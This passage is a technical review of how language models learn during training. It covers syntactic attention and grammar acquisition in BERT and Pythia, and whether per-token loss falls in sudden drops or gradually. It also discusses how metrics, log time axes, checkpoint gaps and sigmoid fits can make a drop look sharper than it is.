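Penalising syntactic attention throughout training prevented the spike in the attachment score and the later break in grammar accuracy. By step 300,000, the penalised models scored about the same as the simple model that uses only the previous four words. This is the best evidence that syntactic attention, or something closely tied to it, helps BERT learn grammar. But the difference in accuracy is a little under two standard errors at both steps, and there were only three seeds.

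The penalty also affects more than syntactic attention. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, so penalising attention between them makes it harder for the model to use nearby words for any purpose. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but not directly related, but Chen and colleagues do not report one. They do acknowledge that the penalty could affect a closely associated structure instead of syntactic attention.

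Rewarding syntactic attention lowered the loss early on, but the model ended up with much worse predictions and roughly the same grammar accuracy. The average loss can reveal little about a particular ability. The penalised models had a lower loss than the rewarded ones at both steps but were worse at grammar.

Chen and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the attachment score and either loss or accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test, across 25 ordinary, finished BERT models that differed only in seed. One explanation is that a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains little from having more. Consistent with this, grammar accuracy in the models rewarded for syntactic attention began to rise sharply before the attachment score had levelled off.

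### A competing strategy

In the penalised models, the loss started to fall sharply around step 6,000, well before the drop in the ordinary models. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has another way to improve its predictions, which normally competes with syntactic attention.

To identify this other strategy, the researchers masked one word in text fragments of different lengths. The penalised models first improved on the longest fragments, at about the time of the early break, and then on progressively shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on how close a word was. The researchers suggest that these models used the meaning of distant words instead of local grammar.

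However, related words are mostly nearby, so a penalty on attention to them would push attention towards distant words anyway. The early break may therefore show what a model does when it cannot easily use nearby words, rather than what an ordinary model would learn if syntactic attention did not interfere.

Models penalised only until step 3,000 acquired syntactic attention sooner than ordinary models, with a larger spike, and their loss at step 100,000 was 0.02 nats lower. This suggests that the penalty did more than obstruct learning. But the small advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. The researchers also chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so the comparison at that step probably overstates the benefit.

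Removing the penalty during the early break, at around step 6,000, produced the worst models on every measure. Removing it later did less damage, but syntactic attention never spiked. Giving every model the same 50,000 steps of training after removing the penalty produced similar results, so the effects of later removal were not just due to a lack of training time.

### Did particular tokens drop?

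Chen and colleagues report only averages, so their results do not show which tokens improved or how suddenly. But a steep drop in the average is more informative than a smooth decline, because the slope of the average is the average of the individual tokens' slopes. If the mean loss on a fixed text falls steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the loss on at least some tokens must fall at least as steeply in that interval. Some tokens in context therefore probably had sudden drops, but the averages cannot show whether they were the tokens that depend on grammar.

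The rise in BLiMP accuracy does not settle this either, because accuracy depends on which of two sentences the model gives the higher probability. Suppose a model gives "themselves" a probability of 30% and "himself" 40% in a sentence where only "themselves" is acceptable. If the probability of "himself" then falls to 5% and those 35 points go to unrelated words, the model's answer becomes correct, but the loss on "themselves" does not change.

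The penalised models are a closer parallel to drops hidden in a smooth curve. After their early break, the average loss declined gradually, while performance on fragments of different lengths jumped at different times. Chen and colleagues suggest that a smooth average can conceal many such transitions. But the fragment results are still averages over 1,000 documents, and they measure probability instead of loss.

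Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, came closer to measuring the relevant tokens. They trained small next-token models for 2,000 steps and extracted the short phrase containing the grammatical contrast from each BLiMP sentence. Across five kinds of grammar, models with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy sooner on pairs whose phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. This suggests that some early success on grammar tests comes from having seen the phrase rather than from a general rule.

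Muckatira and colleagues also added up the losses on the tokens in unseen acceptable phrases. For most of the five kinds of grammar, this total fell substantially while accuracy on the unseen phrases was catching up, and changed very little afterward. This links better grammar to lower loss on the words involved. But the loss on almost all text falls quickly in the first 2,000 steps, so the decline need not be due to grammar. A total over whole phrases could also hide when the loss on individual tokens fell.

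### Grammar in next-token models

Next-token models also learn much of their grammar early. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) measured how often three models with about a billion weights each chose the right verb form for a singular or plural subject. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. The model seemed to learn agreement with irregular plural subjects first, by about 1 billion tokens, and agreement across a distracting clause between subject and verb later.

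That is a thirtyfold increase in training, so the two figures alone do not show a sudden change. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) narrowed the interval using the same Pythia model and ten seeds of a smaller one with 410 million weights. They tested pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000, the median for the smaller models was 96.9%, and the worst seed scored 88.5%.

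The scoring exaggerates how poorly the models did at first. At step 512 they always preferred the singular verb, which would score 50% if each sentence counted separately but scores zero because both sentences in a pair must be right. The improvement was still large on a continuous scale. At step 2,000, the smaller models typically gave the right verb about 28 times the probability of the wrong one, and this ratio was almost the same at the end of training.

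The table compares these results with those for other models. *CxMP* (2026), which tests how well models understand the meaning of grammatical constructions, also tracks BLiMP accuracy in two larger OLMo-2 models.

| Model | Test | Main rise, in training tokens | Mostly flat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | Verb agreement, both forms | 1.1 to 4.2 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Verb agreement | 128 million to 4 billion | 4 billion |
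| OLMo, 1 billion | Verb agreement | By 2 billion, with a further change at 4 billion | 33 billion |
| BLOOM, 1 billion | Verb agreement in several languages | By 6 billion | 55 billion |
| OLMo-2, 7 and 13 billion | All of BLiMP | To about 80% by 50 billion | 50 billion |

The rows differ partly because the tests and available checkpoints differ. BLOOM, for instance, is multilingual, and Bayazit and colleagues found that its early jump varied in size by language. The random seed seems to matter less. *PolyPythias* (2025), which released the extra Pythia seeds, reports highly consistent training across 50 runs, apart from a few outliers.

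In Pythia, syntactic attention also appears before the main rise in grammar accuracy. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that the attachment score jumped at about 512 million tokens and that BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterwards. The order was less clear in small GPT-2 models, where some grammar learning came before the attention pattern that was supposed to enable it. Grammar accuracy began to rise at about 4 million tokens, paused at around 32 to 64 million while syntactic attention formed, and then rose again.

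Aoyama and Wilcox also tried a similar penalty on two-layer GPT-2 models. It lowered the attachment score and BLiMP accuracy, and a stronger penalty lowered accuracy further. This extends the causal result to next-token models, though here too the penalty may affect more than grammar.

A separate drop in the average loss would be hard to find in Pythia because induction heads appear at around step 1,000, midway through the improvement in verb agreement, when the average loss is still falling quickly. In BERT, the grammar transition comes later relative to the initial drop in loss, which may be why it stands out more.

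A model can also change how it handles grammar without a comparable change in its answers. In the billion-weight Pythia model, Yao and colleagues found that at step 2,000, two attention heads in one layer carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in an earlier layer had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. Accuracy fell only from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end. In all ten smaller models, the set of three leading heads also changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

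## How common are sudden drops in ordinary text?

No study has yet counted the tokens in ordinary text whose loss drops suddenly. Researchers have recorded losses on as many as ten million tokens and found clear cases of abrupt change, but they either judged the curves by eye or summarised them in ways that reveal little about steepness. The results suggest that drops as large and late as the one on "Marsh" in the invented table affect a minority of tokens. Smaller drops, which only double or triple the probability of the correct token, may be common.

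### What the studies recorded

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, compared checkpoints of six OPT models, the largest with 175 billion weights. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, tracked the losses of TinyLlama, a model with about a billion weights, while training it further on web pages about mathematics. The table compares these two studies with three from earlier sections.

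| Study | Tokens followed | Models | What varies along each curve | How the researchers summarised the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Part of OPT's validation text | 6 sizes, 125 million to 175 billion weights | Training | Straight-line trend |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 million | 5 seeds, 124 million weights | Training | Five measures, mostly from smoothed curves |
| Michaud and colleagues | About 10 million | 7 sizes of Pythia | Model size | Inspection |
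| Lin and colleagues | About 320,000 | TinyLlama | Further training | Straight-line trend |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million published curves | More than 110 runs, up to 6 billion weights | Training, amount of data or model size | One sigmoid per token |

Only the sigmoid fit measures steepness, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many tokens have steep drops. They sort tokens into four groups (learned, early-learning, late-learning and unlearned) but do not report what share of tokens falls into each.

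### Changes that recur across runs

Chang and colleagues smoothed each curve by fitting 25 connected pieces against the logarithm of the training step. They then took five measures for each token:

- **Final loss** is the average over the last quarter of training.
- **Variability within a run** is how much the loss fluctuates over that last quarter.
- **Age of acquisition** is the point at which the smoothed loss first gets halfway from the level of random guessing to its minimum.
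- **Forgettability** is the sum of all the rises along the smoothed curve.
- **Variability between runs** is how far apart the curves from different seeds are.

None of these shows how steeply loss falls. The researchers count sudden changes only in small groups of extreme cases. For example, 269 of the million tokens were in both the top 5% for forgettability and the lowest 5% for final loss, so the models got worse at predicting them and then recovered. On 92% of these tokens, the smoothed loss rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits (1.7 nats) before falling again. Because the researchers chose these tokens for their large rises and good final predictions, the figure can't be generalized to the rest of the text.

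The better evidence that sudden changes are real is that they recur, since the same token tended to have a similar curve in all five runs. Typically, only about 700 other tokens had curves closer to a given token's curve than its own curve from another run. Chang and colleagues infer that some sudden changes depend on what the model has already learned. The mix of training data stays constant, and the examples just before a drop differ between runs, so neither can explain why the drop comes partway through training in every run.

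However, much of the similarity between curves comes from their height. A token's final loss correlates at 0.98 between runs, compared with 0.84 for age of acquisition and 0.79 for forgettability. So two curves can be close together even if their sudden changes do not line up. The published examples show that some peaks and dips recur, but not what fraction.

Age of acquisition depends mostly on how common a token is. Frequency alone accounts for 76% of its variance, and adding five other features of the token and its context raises this only to 78%. The definition of acquisition probably explains part of the link. With a vocabulary of 50,000, random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits. For a token that makes up 1% of all text, a model that predicts from token frequencies alone has a loss of 6.6 bits. If the lowest loss the model ever reaches on that token is 2 bits, the halfway mark that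 defines acquisition is 8.8 bits, so the token counts as acquired before the model uses context. For a token that makes up one in 50,000, frequencies alone still give a loss of 15.6 bits, so the model must use context to acquire it.

An early age of acquisition can also mean that the model never learned the token. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were both in the earliest 1% to be acquired and in the 1% least likely to follow the four tokens before them. For 96% of these, the loss never fell more than 5% below the level of random guessing. Since the halfway mark is relative to the lowest loss reached, a tiny early improvement was enough to pass it.

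Tokens in common phrases were less prone to forgetting, and the phrase's predictability mattered more than the token's frequency. Later pieces of a word, such as "lane" in "fastlane", ended with low losses but were more prone to forgetting and varied more between runs. This could be partly because a model often has to copy such pieces from earlier in the text.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe later training as the gradual refinement of less likely continuations. This is compatible with sudden changes on individual tokens, because their evidence comes largely from patterns across the whole set of tokens, which many small abrupt changes at different times would also produce.

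### How much of the early change is word statistics?

An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a body of text. A unigram (1-gram) model uses only how common each word is. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words.

In the runs of Chang and colleagues, the language models' losses were most similar to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* extends the finding to models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and to two alternatives to the transformer, Mamba and RWKV.

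At every checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the log-probability that the model gave to each word from the word's frequency, its probability under a 5-gram model, and how close its meaning was to that of the words before it. They describe three phases. In the first, the influence of frequency rises sharply. In the second, it falls while the influence of the 5-gram probability rises. In the third, both change more slowly.

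When word frequency had its strongest influence, the three predictors together explained 86–98% of the variance, depending on the model. An untrained model gives every word about the same probability, so nearly all the differences between words at that point must have come from training. The first drop in a typical loss trajectory therefore comes mostly from the model learning which words are common. Although it looks steep on a plot of the whole run, it should not count as a sudden new ability.

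After the peak, the three predictors explained less of the variance, especially in larger models, but still at least half. This share measures differences between words at one checkpoint, not what the models learned between checkpoints. Common words stay more probable than rare ones whatever else a model learns, so the share could stay above half even if almost all of the later change came from other abilities.

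The researchers tested only single-token words, in single sentences with no capital letters after the first word. This leaves out most names, the later pieces of split words, and anything that repeats material from an earlier sentence, which are the tokens induction heads help with most. So word statistics probably explain less in ordinary text than in the study, and late drops are probably more common.

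The loss on a token can also fall in several stages as a model learns word statistics. Suppose "York" makes up one in 10,000 words. A model that predicts from word frequencies alone has a loss of 9.2 nats on it. If "York" follows "New" a quarter of the time, learning pairs of words lowers the loss to 1.4 nats. If it follows "flew to New" three-quarters of the time, learning longer phrases lowers it to 0.3. The correlations with n-gram models cover thousands of words, so they do not show whether the loss on any one word drops abruptly from one level to the next. The linear theory of Kunstner and Bach predicts that the loss falls gradually for pairs of words.

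### Tokens with little left to learn

Many tokens have little room for a late drop because the model soon predicts them about as well as it ever will. Xia and colleagues looked for these tokens using perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by its probability. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity from some point in training, such as 10% of the way through, to the end. If the line sloped significantly up or down, they classed the token as rising or falling. If the slope was not significant and the perplexity at both ends was within 5% of the average, a difference of only about 0.05 nats in loss, they classed the token as stagnated.

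The share of stagnated tokens grew as training went on, while the shares of rising and falling tokens shrank. Stagnated tokens were mainly prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks. The three classes covered only about 60% of tokens. The rest fluctuated too much to fit any class and could include some tokens with abrupt changes.

On some tokens, the 1.3-billion-weight model's predictions got steadily worse during training, while larger models' predictions got worse and then improved. Xia and colleagues could not find what these tokens had in common. They found that models of different sizes made similar predictions when their overall perplexity was similar, so a small model's training may end before it reaches changes that a larger model goes through.

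Lin and colleagues classified every token by how its loss changed during further training, and they report the share of tokens in each class. They saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens of this training, up to 15 billion, and fitted a straight line to each token's loss across the checkpoints. They then assigned each token to a class based on how much its line rose or fell from start to end.

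| Class | Change along the fitted line | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Down by more than 0.2 nats | 26% |
| Staying low | At most 0.2 nats, ending at or below the average loss | 51% |
| Staying high | At most 0.2 nats, ending above the average loss | 11% |
| Rising | Up by more than 0.2 nats | 12% |

A flat loss does not always mean successful learning, because the loss can stay high, as it does for 11% of tokens. Lin and colleagues suggest that many of these tokens are inherently unpredictable, like "Leeds" in the invented sentence. They also found that the loss fluctuated a great deal for many tokens in the two flat classes. Most of the fluctuating tokens they examined came from messy text, such as timetables, reference lists and strings of symbols.

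A straight line fitted to a token's loss curve cannot distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual one. With 16 evenly spaced checkpoints, counting the starting one, the fitted line falls 1.4 nats whether the loss drops suddenly by 1 nat halfway through or declines steadily by 1.4 nats.

The shares do give a rough upper limit on how common sudden drops are, though. A 1-nat drop gives the smallest fitted fall, 0.33 nats, when it comes right at the start or end. A lasting drop of more than about 0.6 nats would therefore put an otherwise flat token in the falling class whenever it happened. Only 26% of tokens were in that class, so at most about a quarter could have had such a drop.

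This limit applies only to the further training. TinyLlama could already predict ordinary text, so many tokens may have had their main drop long before, and the share of tokens with a sudden drop could be higher over a whole training run. The switch to mathematical pages could also have caused changes that would not occur with a constant mix of data.

### One drop or several?

Michaud and colleagues compared the final losses of seven Pythia models on each token of the same text. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, not counting embeddings. On some tokens, the loss dropped between two neighbouring model sizes and changed little between the other sizes. More often, it fell over several increases in size.

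Michaud and colleagues call tokens whose loss drops suddenly monogenic, a term from genetics for traits that depend on one gene. In the quantization model, predicting such a token requires a single quantum. Predictions of a polygenic token improve with several quanta, which models acquire at different sizes. Michaud and colleagues conclude that most tokens are probably polygenic and that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

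This conclusion comes from looking at many curves, not from counting. Each model in the series is on average about 2.6 times the size of the one before, so even a drop between two neighbouring models could be fairly gradual in terms of size.

If every token's loss dropped suddenly from the same starting value to the same final value, the losses would form two clusters, as they do in the artificial parity task. In Pythia, losses near zero were by far the most common, but the rest did not form a second cluster. Tokens with losses of about 5–10 bits contributed most of the mean. This rules out the simplest version of the theory but not sudden drops in general, because different tokens could start and finish at different losses.

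Wang and colleagues instead concluded that each token typically has one dominant drop. Their sigmoid fit gives the size of the drop, Δ, along with the learning time τ and the sharpness λ described earlier. Δ is negative if the loss rose. In their main run, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.

The model learned many tokens early in training and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. The same pattern appeared as the amount of training data increased, in 50 runs of a smaller model, and as model size increased, in 60 models with about 400 million to 6 billion weights.

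The typical drop was small, with a median Δ of 0.815 nats, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3. The late drop on "Marsh" is 5.8 nats, which multiplies it by about 330. So if the sigmoid fits are right, sudden learning on an ordinary token usually improves the model's prediction moderately, and only sometimes turns a failed prediction into a successful one.

The median fitted drop is 0.815 nats, which is too small to cover all of a token's learning. An untrained model has a loss of more than 10 nats on nearly every token, so the total fall on a typical token must be several times larger. Most of the initial plunge must therefore lie outside the fitted drops. The claim that a token has one dominant drop applies to training after the plunge, when the model has already learned basic word frequencies.

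### Which tokens drop late

In Wang and colleagues' main run, the order of learning fits the evidence from n-grams. Common tokens were learned earlier than rare ones. The researchers also measured how much context each token needed, meaning the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave 90% of the full context's predictive performance. Tokens that needed more context were learned later, and this trend continued past 256 tokens of context.

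Chang and colleagues found almost no effect of context length on age of acquisition, but they measured how much text came before the token, not how much of that text the model needed to predict it. Many tokens with a long context are predictable from the last few words, so the two results are compatible.

Learning times also differed by type of text. The table gives the median drop and its typical width, calculated from the median sharpness and relative to the width for all text.

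| Type of text | Average learning time | Median drop, in nats | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | Early | 0.815 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics | Middle | 0.803 | 0.97 |
| Knowledge, English | Middle | 0.792 | 1.19 |
| Knowledge, Chinese | Middle | 0.829 | 1.00 |
| Questions and answers, English | Late | 0.796 | 1.05 |
| Reasoning | Late | 0.806 | 1.08 |
| Code | Latest | 0.855 | 0.87 |

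The drops differ across types much more in timing than in size or width. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by learning time instead, the average drop again had a similar shape across groups.

If drops have about the same width throughout training, most of them are not very sudden relative to the training that came before. Suppose every drop takes 5,000 steps. A drop centred on step 10,000 then spans half of the elapsed training, which is about as gradual as the window in which induction heads form. A drop centred on step 200,000 spans only 2.5% of the elapsed training and is clearly sudden. Since the model learns most tokens early, sudden drops by this measure would be concentrated among the minority it learns late, such as rare words, code and tokens that depend on distant context.

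Wang and colleagues support their account by reconstructing the slope of the average loss from the learning times and one shared shape. They did this for four small runs of an ordinary transformer with 19 million weights, using different mixes of data and two tokenizers. The reconstruction had an R² of 0.955 to 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that the pieces add up to the average, but it does little to show that each piece is sudden, since gradual curves can have the same sum.

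The learning times were also useful. The researchers identified training passages with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and showed a 290-million-weight model more of these passages during that period. The validation loss fell 11% faster. In a second experiment, they fitted each passage's loss with a smooth power law, used it to predict which passages would improve most, and got a speed-up of about 12%. Knowing when a model can learn from a passage helps, but the benefit does not depend on modelling the learning as sudden.

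### What the two accounts disagree about

The findings of several improvements and of one dominant drop conflict partly because the studies compared loss along different axes. Michaud and colleagues varied model size, while the main run of Wang and colleagues followed a single model through training. If every model had one drop on a given token, but larger models ended at a lower loss after it, the token would have one drop in each training run and still improve at several model sizes.

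That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also fitted curves across model sizes, again with one drop per token. But their models covered a much narrower range. Their largest model used about 12 times as much computation per token as their smallest, while the largest Pythia model had about 340 times as many non-embedding weights as the smallest. If the loss on a token drops at 50 million, 300 million and 2 billion weights, the Pythia models would show all three drops, but Wang and colleagues' models would show only the last.

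A single unusual run matters less with 60 models than with seven. With seven sizes and one run of each, a chance difference between two models can look like a step or hide one.

The methods also differ in how many drops they can find. Someone inspecting a curve can see any number, including some that are only noise, whereas a sigmoid has exactly one. A close sigmoid fit therefore doesn't show that a token's loss dropped only once. If the loss falls in two equal steps, at checkpoints 30 and 70 out of 100, the best-fitting sigmoid is centred on checkpoint 50, where the loss is flat, and still explains nearly 90% of the variance.

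Even with a perfect record of every drop, both descriptions might fit the same token. Suppose a token's loss falls by 0.3, 2.0 and 0.4 nats at three different times. The token is polygenic because its loss improves more than once, but it also has a dominant drop that accounts for 74% of the improvement. The two groups would differ only in which of these facts they emphasised.

The disagreement is about predictions that depend on several things the model has to learn. Michaud and colleagues assume that learning each one lowers the loss on its own, so the loss on such a token should fall in several smaller drops. Wang and colleagues suggest that the token becomes easy only once the model has learned the last of them, so its loss should fall in one large drop after a long wait.

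The first view seems more plausible for most ordinary text, where partial knowledge usually helps, and the second for tasks like the odd-or-even problems described earlier, where it does not. Copying is in between, because knowing what kind of word to expect helps a little, but the large drop requires the previous-token head and the induction head to work together.

A third possibility is that many tokens have no distinct drop, which would fit the power-law curves that *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports for many tokens in OLMo-2. Wang and colleagues reject power laws for individual tokens, but mainly from example curves, and they chose the examples in their larger collection for their clear signal. Neither study reports fitting both shapes to the same tokens and comparing the results. Researchers could use the million trajectories that Wang and colleagues have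 published to make that comparison, and to count how many tokens have a drop that is narrow relative to its learning time.

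## Are the drops real, or products of how the curves are drawn and fitted?

Some sudden drops are real changes in how fast a model improves on a token, but plots and fitted curves can make a drop look sharper than it is. Plotting probability instead of loss, using a logarithmic time axis, or leaving a long gap between checkpoints can make steady progress look like a jump. A long flat stretch in the loss is harder to attribute to plotting or fitting, especially if the drop that ends it also appears in other runs.

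### Probability, loss and rank

One way to describe steady progress on a token is by the log-odds of the correct answer, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). z is zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. In the invented example below, z rises by 1 every 1,000 steps. The last column assumes that a single rival token gets all the remaining probability.

| Step | Log-odds z | Probability | Loss in nats | Is the correct token ranked first? |
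|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 6.00 | No |
| 2,000 | −4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | No |
| 4,000 | −2 | 0.119 | 2.13 | No |
| 6,000 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | Tied |
| 8,000 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 12,000 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.00 | Yes |

The probability seems to jump, gaining 76 percentage points between steps 4,000 and 8,000 and only about 23 in the other 8,000 steps. The loss, which equals ln(1 + e^−z), falls almost in a straight line from 6.0 to 0.7 at step 6,000 and then flattens. The rank changes at a single step.

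Chang and colleagues tracked log-probabilities because, with 50,000 possible tokens, most probabilities are very low, and a logarithm keeps the differences between them visible.

The loss and the log-odds are linked by

dL/dt = −(1 − p) × dz/dt

While p is small, the loss falls about as fast as z rises, so a steady rise in z cannot produce a plateau followed by a drop. If the loss stays flat at a high level, z has stalled too. z can keep rising with almost no effect on the loss only after the token becomes likely.

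This matters for the Pythia experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, who plot the probability of the correct token and date a capability from the first checkpoint where that token ranks top. The date alone cannot show that the change was sudden, because a steady rise in z also crosses the threshold at a particular step. The date also depends on how the other tokens share the remaining probability. In the table, the correct token overtakes its single rival at step 6,000. If 100 rivals shared the remaining probability equally, it would rank first from about step 1,400, with the same loss at every step.

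The jumps in probability are better evidence. In the 410-million-weight model, the probability on the repeated string jumped to about 60% between neighbouring checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. If z had instead risen steadily from its untrained level of about −10.8 to 0.4 (a probability of 60%) at step 72,000, the probability would have taken about 21,000 steps to go from 5% to 60%. The rise in z must therefore have sped up a great deal.

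The probability plot cannot rule out a slow improvement before the jump. If the probability had first risen slowly from 0.001% to 1%, which would be barely visible on the plot, the loss would have fallen by 6.9 nats before the jump and by only another 4.1 during it. The sudden drop in loss would still be real, but smaller. Plotting the logarithm of the same probabilities would show whether this happened.

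Baherwani and colleagues plot loss rather than probability in their artificial odd-or-even task, so the probability scale cannot explain the drops there. But that task gives no credit for partial knowledge, so it shows that loss can drop suddenly, not that it did so on the Pythia prompts.

### Metrics with a threshold

Accuracy can exaggerate a change even more than probability does. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps in ability between smaller and larger models come from the choice of metric. Suppose that a model must produce ten tokens, that it gets each one right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

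| Accuracy on each token | Accuracy on the whole answer | Total loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |

(In the last column, p stands for the probability the model gives to each correct token.) A researcher who scores only complete answers would see almost no improvement until the model was getting most tokens right, even though the loss had been falling throughout.

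The objection is strong against claims that rest on accuracy alone. It is weaker against the grammar transition in BERT, where Chen and colleagues replaced both accuracy scores with continuous measures and still found abrupt changes. Continuous measures avoid thresholds, but they can still make a steady change look like a jump, as probability does in the first table. BERT's average loss is stronger evidence, because it also fell steeply over the same period and involves neither a threshold nor a choice between two answers.

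Per-token loss avoids the threshold problem for the same reason. So the metric objection applies to many claims about capabilities, but not to a loss trajectory with a clear plateau and drop.

### Linear and logarithmic time

A logarithmic time axis can make a steady decline look like a plateau followed by a sudden drop. Suppose a token's loss falls at a constant rate for 100,000 steps. On a linear axis, the curve is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the first 10,000 steps take up 80% of the width but include only a tenth of the fall.

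Exponential decay has no plateau, but it looks like a sigmoid when plotted against the logarithm of time. A linear time axis instead squeezes early changes against the left edge, which makes them look like sudden drops.

Dividing a drop's width by its learning time avoids both distortions. The ratio is 1.6 for the steady decline and about 3.2 for the exponential one, so neither counts as sudden on either axis. The table compares four changes described earlier, using the full interval for each.

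| Change | Steps | Share of steps | Share of log steps | Width ÷ centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement in Pythia (accuracy) | 512–2,000 of 143,000 | 1% | 11% | 1.2 |
| Induction heads in small models | About 2,500–5,000 of 10,000 | 25% | 7.5% | 0.67 |
| Average loss of BERT | 20,000–30,000 of 300,000 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0.40 |
| Loss on "Marsh" (invented) | 20,000–21,000 of 30,000 | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.05 |

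The verb agreement result looks the most sudden on a linear axis and the least sudden on a logarithmic one. The drops in BERT and on "Marsh" take up the same share of their training runs, but "Marsh" has a far longer plateau relative to its drop.

One argument against calling these changes sudden is that all known transitions take up more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 100,000 steps, a change of that size could start at step 50,000 and end near step 89,000, which few people would call abrupt. Induction heads and verb agreement fit the claim. BERT falls slightly short at 3.2%, but its share rises to 7.1% if the axis starts at step 1,000 instead of step 1. The ratio of width to learning time doesn't depend on where the axis starts.

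The jumps in Pythia are harder to reconcile with the argument. A change that takes at most 1,000 steps around step 72,000 covers about 0.1% of the run on a logarithmic scale. Even if a slow improvement came first, the final part was fast. The 5% figure probably describes averages better than single tokens, because averaging tokens that drop at slightly different times spreads the change over a longer interval.

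The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can also distort the time axis. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training, a period called warm-up. If a loss would decay exponentially at a constant learning rate, raising the rate steadily from zero makes the loss decay as e^(−kt²) instead, with a short plateau at the start. The drop's width is then about 1.4 times the time taken to reach the halfway point, so warm-up alone doesn't produce a very sudden drop. Lowering the learning rate later can also make the loss on many tokens fall faster at the same time. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main run by keeping the learning rate constant after it rose over the first 10% of training.

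Their typical fitted drop is about 14 units wide, but they do not state the unit. It would take up 14% of that run if the run were 100 units long and 1.4% if it were 1,000. The unit is very unlikely to be the natural logarithm of the step, because the step count would then have to grow more than a millionfold during one drop.

### Gaps between checkpoints

When a loss falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, we know only that the drop took no longer than the gap between them. The data can therefore show that the drop was sudden only if that gap is short compared with the training so far.

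When checkpoints are saved at every doubling of the step count, the gap between two consecutive checkpoints is about 0.67 of the training steps elapsed at its midpoint. A gradual change can then look like a vertical line, and the data cannot show anything sharper than the induction-head transition. Pythia checkpoints that are 1,000 steps apart have the same ratio of about 0.67 for a drop between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the ratio falls to 0.05 near step 20,000 and 0.01 near step 100,000. The late jumps on the Pythia prompts are therefore more convincing than early ones would be.

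Chang and colleagues' checkpoints are close enough together to identify sharp drops through most of the run, but not near the start. At step 1,000, the gap between checkpoints is about 125 steps, which is over a tenth of the training so far.

The loss on one token can rise or fall because of the last few batches, so saving checkpoints more often records more of this noise rather than removing it. A drop is more believable if the loss stays down. Baherwani and colleagues relied on this kind of persistence when they used binary search to find the first checkpoint that gave the correct answer, which let them check only a few of the 154. The search works only if the model stays correct after that checkpoint, which they verified.

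### What a good fit can show

A sigmoid fit always returns a learning time, whether or not the token had a sudden drop. A straight decline looks like the middle of a very wide sigmoid. An exponential decay looks like the end of one, because well after the learning time τ,

1 − σ(λ(t − τ)) ≈ e^(−λ(t − τ))

If the fit allows τ to fall before the first checkpoint and puts no limit on the size of the drop, the fitted curve can match an exponential decay arbitrarily closely. If t is the logarithm of the training step, that exponential decay is a power law in the training step. A close fit is therefore not evidence of a plateau. The plateau has to be visible in the data, with τ well inside the recorded part of training.

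Wang and colleagues applied a filter of this kind in one comparison on their arithmetic task, keeping the 5,955 of 10,000 examples whose learning times fell within the range of the checkpoints in each of two runs. This removes curves whose supposed drop lies outside the data, but it keeps slow declines whose fitted centre falls in the middle of training.

Random drift can also look like a drop. Suppose a token's loss follows a random walk, moving up or down by a random amount at each checkpoint. Even with no learning, on average about 61% of the variance in such a curve lies along half a cosine wave, which closely resembles a sigmoid. Real losses are not pure random walks, but successive checkpoints share most of their history, so their fluctuations need not be independent. A sigmoid that explains 60% of the variance in a noisy loss curve could therefore be fitting drift.

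The similarity between fitted drops is limited evidence that the drops are real, because the fitting itself could produce it. On the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues lined up the learning pulses, the humps in the rate at which loss falls, and found that a single shape accounted for 86.3% of their combined energy (their total squared size). But the slope of every sigmoid is a symmetrical hump, so pulses taken from sigmoid fits would look alike whatever the original curves looked like. The raw curves for this task are more persuasive because they show a plateau at the level of guessing without any fitting.

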